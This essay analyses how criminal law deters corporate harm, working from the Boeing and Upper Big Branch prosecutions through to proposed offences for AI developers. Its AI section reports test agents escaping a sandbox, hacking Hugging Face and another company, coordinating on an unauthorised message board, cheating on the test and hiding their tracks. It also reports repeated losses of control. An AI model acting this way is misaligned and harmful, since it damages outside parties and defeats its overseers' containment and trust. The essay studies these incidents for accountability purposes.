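Boeing reported revenue of about $101 billion for 2018, the year of the first crash. The two fines together equal less than two days of that revenue, and all the payments in the table equal about 13 days. The largest item compensated Boeing's airline customers, whom it would probably have had to pay anyway. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reported that Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for the 2021 settlement. This exactly equals the fine plus the families' fund, which suggests that Boeing had already set aside the money for the airlines.

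The company paid these sums, so its shareholders bore most of the cost. No senior executive faced criminal charges. As Admati and colleagues argue, a fine on a company deters its managers only if it changes what they gain or lose, and neither agreement guaranteed that it would.

The FAA's decision to ground the plane put more pressure on Boeing than the prosecution did. The 737 MAX could not carry passengers in the United States for 20 months, and compensating airlines cost Boeing seven times as much as the first fine. During the grounding, Boeing made MCAS less powerful and redesigned it to use two sensors instead of one. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, two months before prosecutors filed the charge, so the 2021 agreement cannot have caused these changes. At most, Boeing may have acted partly from fear of the investigation.

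The evidence on Boeing's later conduct is mostly discouraging. Prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement during its term, and in September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations, some connected to the Alaska Airlines accident. That fine equals about 16 minutes of Boeing's 2018 revenue. When the Justice Department asked the court to drop the case in 2025, it said Boeing had made "meaningful progress" on its anti-fraud programme, but it had a reason to emphasise improvement.

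### The case against Don Blankenship

At Upper Big Branch, by contrast, the regulator already knew about many of the violations. In 2009 alone, federal inspectors identified 549 violations at Massey Energy's mine. Many involved poor ventilation or accumulations of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion on April 5, 2010. *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship* (Wynn, 2017), an appeal judgment, set out the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as courts do after a conviction.

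Massey could expect inspectors to catch its safety violations, but the fines were too small to deter it. The employee in charge of the mine told a grand jury that Blankenship thought it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". A senior safety official had warned Blankenship that the attitude at many Massey operations was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Congress had toughened the penalties for mine operators in 1977 because many still found it cheaper to pay fines than to make repairs.

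In the terms of Becker's model, punishment was likely but cost less than obeying the law. This also qualifies the finding that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Nagin's evidence mostly concerns offenders who already face substantial sentences, and it gives no reason to think that frequent inspections will deter a company that can treat each fine as an ordinary expense.

A grand jury indicted Blankenship in November 2014, more than four and a half years after the explosion. At trial he faced three charges: conspiring to violate mine safety standards and to defraud safety regulators, making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission about Massey's safety record, and securities fraud. After a six-week trial in 2015, the jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate the safety standards.

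This was a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime in US law. Wall, Wood and colleagues explain in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's response to Blankenship's Supreme Court petition, that a first wilful violation of a mine safety standard carries at most a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. A conspiracy to commit a misdemeanour cannot carry a longer sentence than the misdemeanour itself. Blankenship received the maximum prison term and fine. The charges of deceiving investors were felonies, so he could have faced a longer sentence for lying to shareholders about safety than for conspiring to break mine safety rules.

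Prosecutors did not have to prove that he caused the explosion. That made the case easier to win, but it also meant the 29 deaths could not raise the maximum sentence.

### Why prosecutors could reach him

The law applied to anyone who "operates, controls, or supervises" a mine, and Blankenship supervised this one unusually closely. He received daily reports of its violations. He ordered the mine to reopen a section that lacked a legally required airway, and a staff cut less than two months before the explosion would have needed his approval.

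Blankenship even recorded his own conversations, and in one recording he said that the safety official's written warning would be terrible to have to disclose in a lawsuit if the company had a fatal accident. Wall and colleagues also list three other Massey employees whom prosecutors had already convicted, including a division president who pleaded guilty. The employee in charge of the mine, whom prosecutors had threatened to charge, testified against Blankenship but denied under cross-examination that the two had conspired.

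The trial judge told jurors that reckless disregard of a safety standard could count as wilful. Coal industry associations objected that this would discourage executives from overseeing safety in detail, because knowing less would lower their legal risk. Wynn replied that an operator who closes his eyes to safety requirements can also be reckless. His reply partly answers Coffee's worry about executives who avoid learning what their juniors do. But prosecutors still need evidence that an executive deliberately avoided knowing, and they would have had much less of it if Blankenship had kept less meticulous records.

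Blankenship finished his prison term in May 2017, seven years after the explosion. Before the trial, prosecutors failed to give him documents that department policy required them to disclose, according to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), but the appeals court let the conviction stand.

Prison could do little to change how Blankenship ran mines, because he had left Massey at the end of 2010. Alpha Natural Resources bought the company the following year and agreed to a $209 million settlement with the Justice Department over the disaster, so Massey's former managers did not bear the cost.

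His conviction may have frightened other mining executives. Deaths in US coal mines fell after 2010, but inspectors also became more active and the industry shrank, so it is unclear how much the prosecution contributed. Both disasters happened because existing deterrents had failed, and nobody can count the executives who repaired a ventilation system or disclosed a software change because they feared prosecution. Two cases with small penalties also cannot establish whether a long prison sentence, or a fine worth a year's profit, would have deterred the people involved.

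### Convicting a manager without proof of guilty knowledge

For certain regulatory offences, US prosecutors do not need evidence of what an executive knew, such as Blankenship's recordings. This responsible corporate officer doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him after the company shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, but they did not show that he knew anything was wrong with them. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that customers cannot check their medicine, so Congress could place the risk on people with the power to prevent the danger. The dissenting justices objected that guilt should be personal.

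The court clarified the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in an Acme warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again when they returned. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. A manager can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

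The doctrine makes conviction more likely, but judges and legislators are reluctant to impose severe punishment without proof of fault. That may be a good tradeoff if certainty matters more than severity. Convictions can still lead to prison. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced two egg-company executives to three months in prison after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences the next year.

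Wynn gives two reasons for holding officers personally liable: the judgment-proof problem, and the possibility that officers who face no personal risk may treat fines as a "license fee" for illegal business. Both apply to any company that could cause a catastrophe. But the doctrine works only where legislators have created a suitable offence. It could not have supported the charge against Boeing, because conspiracy to defraud requires intent.

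### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

British prosecutors faced a different obstacle. Courts would convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged it with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990 because they could not prove the case against any sufficiently senior person. This test is harder to meet in larger companies, where knowledge and responsibility are divided among more people.

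The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 was an attempt to fix this. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim. Failures by senior management must form a substantial part of the breach. Prosecutors can therefore combine the failings of several managers, even if none of them is individually guilty of manslaughter. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to publicise its conviction. Nobody can go to prison under the Act, but prosecutors can still charge individuals with ordinary manslaughter.

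The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees. A young geologist had died when a trial pit collapsed on him. The court fined the company £385,000 and accepted that the fine might put it out of business. Most of the companies convicted since then have also been small or medium-sized, and none has been nearly as large as Boeing. Prosecutors could often have identified a directing mind in a company of eight people under the old law.

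US federal prosecutions follow a similar pattern. About 70% of the companies prosecuted from 1992 to 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6% had 1,000 or more, according to official figures cited in *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tougher enforcement.

The senior management test probably protects large companies to some extent, because their directors can leave safety to local managers, whereas in a firm of eight people the person supervising the pit may well be the director. But the figures do not prove that prosecutors favour large companies, since most companies are small and large ones can afford better safety departments. British prosecutors can also charge a large company under health and safety law, where they do not have to prove a gross breach or a failure by senior management.

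## AI developers under existing criminal law: the Hugging Face breach and the Florida investigation

Prosecutors accused people at Boeing and Massey Energy of choosing to deceive a regulator or to ignore safety rules. When an AI system causes harm by itself, prosecutors may find that nobody chose to do anything the criminal law forbids. Two cases in 2026 raised this problem. In April, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT, a chatbot made by OpenAI, had helped a man accused of a mass shooting. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

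### The July breach and similar intrusions

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the agents also hacked at least one other company, and were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks.

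The damage was small. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August and called the breach a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

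The breach prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to review its own tests. It found three unnoticed intrusions from test environments its staff had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK cautions that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the state's claims.

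Deterrence depends heavily on the chance of being caught, and in these cases even the companies often failed to notice what their agents had done. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. Prosecutors will never learn of an intrusion that neither the developer nor the victim notices.

### A hacking charge, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Its basic offence requires prosecutors to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it.

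The act is easy to prove, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and accessed the datasets. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can put it on trial, but that alone would not protect its developer. If a criminal releases a program that breaks into a bank, the law treats the break-in as the criminal's own act.

Lack of authorisation is not much harder to show, since Hugging Face never gave OpenAI permission to enter its systems. Afterwards, Hugging Face chose not to sue and formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The partnership doesn't excuse the break-in, and prosecutors can bring charges without the victim's consent, but a victim whose business benefits from the defendant's goodwill is unlikely to press for them.

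The charge fails for lack of intent, at least on the public facts. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack practice targets inside the sandbox, and were entitled to have them do so. Nobody has produced evidence that any staff member wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose 1988 worm spread through the early internet and disabled many more computers than he expected. The court upheld it because he had meant the worm to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to disable them. By contrast, OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend any entry into other people's computers.

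Charging the company instead of a person does not solve this, because under respondeat superior some employee must still have committed the crime. US courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. If one engineer knew that the sandbox was weak and another knew that the agents were aggressive, a court could find that the company knew of the danger, but that would not show that it intended to break into Hugging Face.

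Slabe concludes that no criminal offence squarely fits what the agents did, although a human who did the same would have committed several crimes. US law requires an employee with a guilty mind, and English law requires a senior manager acting within their authority. An AI agent is neither, so he considers the conduct criminal in substance but out of the law's reach.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a way around this, which Slabe discusses. Courts or Congress would treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it, much as if the system were an employee. This would settle who acted, but a court would still have to establish the company's state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the approach leaves out how good the company's safeguards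 were. He would prefer a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system.

### Recklessness and negligence

Slabe is right about the hacking charge, but his argument is less convincing for crimes that do not require intent. The people who decide to test an agent can be reckless or negligent about what it might do, even if the agent itself has no guilty mind.

The hacking law itself is of little help. One of its more serious offences covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer, so recklessness about the access is not enough.

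California's allegations would fit a charge of recklessness if a suitable offence existed. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, deliberately removed their protections for testing, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

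A criminal case could depend on whether an employee missed the signs or saw them and carried on, because the first is at most negligent and the second is reckless. If the employee knew the agents were inside somebody else's computers and kept the test running, a prosecutor could argue that the access had become intentional. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge might not protect the employee, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. California could leave the question open because it brought a civil suit and does not have to prove a crime.

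Prosecutors have tried before to hold makers of dangerous technology criminally liable for recklessness, with little success. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The state argued that Ford's executives knew about the flaw and left it alone to save money, but a jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

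The California case *People v. Knoller* is more promising for a prosecutor. Marjorie Knoller kept two powerful dogs that she admitted she was not strong enough to control. People warned her repeatedly, and the dogs were out of control or threatened someone in about 30 incidents before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder. On appeal, the California Supreme Court held that for this kind of murder, a defendant must be aware of endangering another person's life but need not intend to kill.

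An AI agent is more like Knoller's dogs than like a fuel tank, because it acts by itself and its owner can watch it misbehave. More than 80 losses of control would be a lot of warnings, but the state has not said how many came before July, and only those could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A developer might also have good reason to think that earlier escapes threatened data, not lives.

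All of these cases involved deaths. If an agent disabled a hospital's computers and patients died, prosecutors in many places could charge manslaughter or reckless homicide without proving that anybody intended the break-in. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, prosecutors would not need to identify one person guilty of the whole crime. Many US states also make it an offence to recklessly put people in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt, but the attack on Hugging Face probably put nobody in such danger.

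The gap is therefore widest for intrusions that injure nobody. This is bad for deterrence, because these intrusions are the warnings that come while a catastrophe can still be prevented.

Prosecutors dealt with a similar gap in the Boeing case by charging the company with deceiving its regulator. That charge is harder to bring against an AI developer, which may not have to tell a regulator anything and so may never make a false statement to one. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

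### The Florida criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and are seeking the death penalty. In this case prosecutors can try to prove the intent of a human suspect, but he did not work for OpenAI.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, saying that Ikner, the alleged gunman, may have used ChatGPT. Authorities allege that he used it to find out, for example, when the student union was busiest. The investigation also covered self-harm by minors and risks to national security, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors* (2026). Later that month the state began a criminal investigation,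 as FOX 13 Tampa Bay reported in *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

To convict OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, prosecutors would have to prove a conscious intention that the crime take place. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime with that intention as guilty of the crime itself. Nobody at OpenAI is likely to have wanted a mass shooting, and a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what its makers wanted.

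Just Security compares two federal prosecutions to show what evidence of such an intention might look like. Employees of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, rewrote the advertisements to hide what they offered and coached customers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

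The guide draws three questions from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. The second and third strongly favour OpenAI, which says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, presumably nearly all for lawful purposes. The first favours the company less, because a chatbot can tailor its answers to one person's plan, which a parcel service cannot do. But Backpage's employees gave that help themselves, whereas software generated ChatGPT's answers and probably no employee saw them at the time. The busiest hours of a student union are also harmless information in most conversations.

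A second theory would be that OpenAI knew Ikner was dangerous and did nothing. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors* reports that a lawyer for one victim's family claims the company had identified him as a potential risk and failed to alert the authorities. If that is true, at least one person at OpenAI may have known about the risk. But criminal law punishes a failure to act only where there was a legal duty to do so, and people generally have no duty to report what a stranger might do. Prosecutors would have to find such a duty or persuade a court to recognise one.

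Uthmeier said in April that he would issue subpoenas. The most useful records would show whether a person reviewed Ikner's conversations, when, and what they decided. Without them, prosecutors would have a transcript but no evidence of a guilty mind. OpenAI promised to cooperate, and a spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

The state had apparently not charged OpenAI or any of its employees by early December 2026, but the investigation has become an issue in Ikner's case. His lawyers asked in October for everything the state had learned about ChatGPT, including anything that could help him "as it pertains to issues Of guilt or penalty", and the court heard arguments over the evidence on 1 December, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. His trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027. An accomplice's guilt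 does not reduce the killer's, so Florida could in principle convict both. But if the state stresses ChatGPT's influence, it may help the defence argue against a death sentence.

Uthmeier has also announced plans to seek new penalties for chatbot companies whose products help people commit crimes. This may mean he doubts existing law is enough, although an attorney general might well want new powers anyway.

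### Florida's civil case

Separately from its criminal investigation, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they released a product they knew to be unsafe. It was the first such suit by a state, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, 2026, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

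The injunction could do more to prevent a catastrophe than a conviction for the shooting, because it would restrict OpenAI before any further harm occurred. It is also ambitious, because a state judge would be controlling a company's research based on a case that is mostly about consumers and children. Victims' families and survivors have brought their own suits in federal court, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them.

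### Inquiries by other states

Other states have used civil powers too. The table lists the main government actions against OpenAI.

| Authority | Type | Subject | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Criminal | University shooting | Investigation opened in April |
| Florida | Civil | Consumer protection and violence | Suit in June; injunction request in September |
| Coalition of 15 states | Civil | Hugging Face breach | Demand for records and tighter controls in August |
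| Alabama | Civil | Consumer protection | Subpoena in August |
| Eight states | Civil | Safety of children and other vulnerable users | Separate suits on 14 October |
| California | Civil | Hugging Face breach and other losses of control | Subpoena made public on 1 October; suit on 16 November |

These states mostly rely on consumer-protection law, which generally does not require a guilty mind. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and engaging in unfair competition, partly by telling the public that its tests were strictly controlled. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

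California is asking for an injunction and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for a large AI company. If it instead counted one million users who had each read a misleading statement, they would owe $5 billion. The company cannot know in advance which method a court will choose, so it is hard to say how much the threat of this penalty deters.

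### Whether companies changed their conduct

OpenAI changed its practices after the breach. It said in August that it was isolating its sandboxes better, restricting internet access and increasing its monitoring. But it had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, and the story was in the news around the world, so it had ample reason to act without any threat from a prosecutor. The breach also led Anthropic to review its tests without a state ordering it to.

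The new measures were also incomplete. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, but two hours is still a long time for a system that can act without human help.

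The inquiries have had a clearer effect on what OpenAI discloses. California learned of more than 80 losses of control, three times as many as the company had made public. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by early October OpenAI had also alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. The warnings came around the time California revealed its subpoena, but the company may already have been planning them.

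Legal pressure can also make a company more secretive. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. The state built its complaint partly on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. A competitor that sees this may publish less about its own failures or look for them less carefully, and it could then miss incidents like the three intrusions that Anthropic found only because it went looking.

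The evidence from the shootings is more discouraging. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar because of violent content, but did not tell the police, having judged that her conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Altman published a letter of regret in April, and the province is now suing OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the conversations into the public record over the company's objections, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

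That same day, 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI and other companies to ask for stronger safeguards against gun violence. They complained that OpenAI still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. Florida's criminal investigation had been open for more than seven months by then.

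## Proposed new crimes for AI developers

Suppose a lab's own rules require a containment test before staff run any agent that can hack. A manager skips the test to save a week, though nobody at the lab wants to cause harm. The agent escapes its sandbox, then enters and disables a hospital's network, and two patients die while doctors cannot see their records.

Prosecutors could consider a manslaughter charge once the patients had died, but they probably could not convict anyone of hacking. Several politicians and legal scholars want to close this gap with new offences, or with new rules for applying old ones. Some of their proposals would make the lab criminally liable as soon as it builds the agent, while others would do so only when the hospital's network fails, which is too late to protect the patients.

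### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The heaviest penalties appear in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce safety rules.

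The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A good chatbot arguably meets that description already. The press release for the bill's introduction, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

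The ban would affect companies long before they built a superintelligence, because the bill also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics. Del Schlangen quotes this provision in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such characteristics and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. Internal use counts as deployment. One characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

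The pause uses a simpler test, generally covering systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that were still unreleased. Afterwards, companies would need federal approval before deploying one.

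Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting independently of a company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forced dissolution, which would cancel the company's charter and permanently close its business.

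Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, especially under this bill, because it forbids building certain systems whether or not they cause harm. A prosecutor would probably have to show only that an executive knew the system might have a forbidden trait, even if the executive expected no harm from it. The company's own test results could prove that knowledge.

In the hospital case, the lab would break the law by building an agent that could hack past restrictions. Skipping the containment test would not affect its guilt until the new department wrote a rule requiring one. A careful lab that built the same agent would be just as guilty, so the ban gives a company a reason not to build such an agent but little extra reason to contain one it has already built.

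The penalties create a similar problem, because a company that already faces dissolution for having a forbidden system has little more to lose by hiding it and continuing. Legislators usually avoid this by punishing worse conduct more severely, so that an offender always has a reason to stop. The ten-year industry ban and the loss of a licence could serve as lighter penalties for early or minor breaches if prosecutors used them that way.

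The bill has not become law. It went to committee in both chambers, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he hopes some Republicans would support. President Trump could veto either version. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill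 to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe would leave companies free to build powerful systems and punish them if those systems cause serious harm. He models his proposal on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

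His version for AI would require prosecutors to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so an agent that escaped during testing would count. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

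Slabe's offence goes further than the British law in one respect, because it requires only harm. Section 199 applies only if somebody has already committed fraud, which requires a guilty mind. Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would not have to show that an agent's conduct matched the definition of hacking or manslaughter. A case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach would probably fail on that requirement under existing law.

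The reversed burden matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can establish whether the hospital agent's sandbox was properly sealed, because the lab kept few records. In an ordinary criminal case, that uncertainty helps the lab. Under Slabe's offence the lab would lose, so it would have a strong reason to run and document its tests. He justifies reversing the burden because the company holds the evidence. The reversal also reduces the advantage that Coffee says executives gain from staying ignorant.

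Slabe describes his proposed crime as a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. American courts might object, since prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), however, the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a defence of extreme emotional disturbance, though it warned that there were limits to how far legislatures could shift the burden. Slabe's offence would probably test those limits, because prosecutors would not have to prove any fault.

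In the hospital case, the lab would almost certainly be convicted if the harm passed the threshold, because it skipped its own test and could hardly call its precautions reasonable. But if the agent had stopped at the hospital's login page, the lab would have committed no offence. Slabe leaves the threshold to legislators. Setting it at mass deaths would let companies ignore every earlier warning, while setting it low enough to cover a minor intrusion might make a criminal conviction seem disproportionate.

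Slabe's proposed offence also applies only to companies. A manager who skipped the test would face no personal liability, so the offence's effect would depend on how the company treated that manager. Yet as a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that do apply to individuals, with up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death.

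Another of his examples would be a better model for preventing catastrophes. US law makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after failing to do so. Prosecutors can bring that charge without tracing a particular harm to the missing safeguards. An equivalent offence for AI would punish a lab for wilfully running dangerous agents without an adequate containment programme. Prosecutors could then charge the lab in the example before the agent reached the hospital, if they could show that the skipped test was part of a wider failure and not a single lapse.

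### Treating the AI as an employee

Diamantis would keep existing crimes but attribute an AI system's acts to the company behind it. Slabe objects that this would make the company's safeguards irrelevant. If the hospital agent escaped from a well-tested sandbox through a flaw that nobody could have found, the law would still treat the act as the company's. Ordinary respondeat superior has the same defect, since a US company can be convicted of a crime committed by an employee who disobeyed clear instructions. Prosecutors soften that rule by considering compliance programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, and they could do the same here.

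Diamantis's approach has an advantage over Slabe's offence because a break-in is already a crime even if it harms nobody. The company could be guilty as soon as the agent entered the hospital's network to obtain information, even if the network never failed. This could cover intrusions that injure nobody, which existing law handles worst.

But a court would still need a pattern of harmful conduct to infer the company's state of mind. If the hospital agent's escape was the lab's first, the lab would probably not be convicted, because there would be no pattern. After 20 similar escapes, a court might well infer that the company accepted such break-ins as a consequence of testing. The approach is therefore likely to deter repeated carelessness better than a single disastrous mistake, even though a company's first incident might be a catastrophe.

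### Florida's plan for chatbots

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in September 2026 that he would push for criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The plan addresses the problem he faces in the university shooting, where existing law requires conscious intent that the crime take place.

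The new offence's effect will depend on the level of fault that legislators require. If prosecutors must still prove that someone at the company intended to help the criminal, it will add little. If they need only prove that a criminal received useful information from a chatbot, a company could be guilty because its chatbot said when a student union was busiest. Requiring recklessness would be more sensible. The offence could then cover a company whose staff had read a user's violent plans and let the chatbot continue to help, but not one whose chatbot had answered an innocent-looking question.

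An aiding offence would not normally apply to the hospital case, because no human criminal received help. If a user had told the agent to attack the hospital, the offence would apply, but the company would usually be liable only once the user had committed or attempted a crime. Florida's plan could discourage careless responses to dangerous users, but it has little to do with agents that cause harm on their own.

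### Strict criminal liability

A legislature could also make developers criminally liable without proof of fault. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's network, the company that developed it would be guilty no matter how careful it had been. Prosecutors would no longer have to work out who knew what in a large company, so convictions would be more certain.

Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for serious offences. The Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when punishment and stigma are severe. He also thinks that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. Strict liability suits the transport of nuclear waste, because society loses little if some of that activity is deterred. AI has many more beneficial uses, so he is more worried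 about punishing careful developers.

The judgment-proof problem is another reason to allow a defence. A company that could not pay for the damage from a disaster has more reason to buy safeguards if taking reasonable care frees it from liability. Slabe's defence would provide that incentive, as long as courts could recognise reasonable care.

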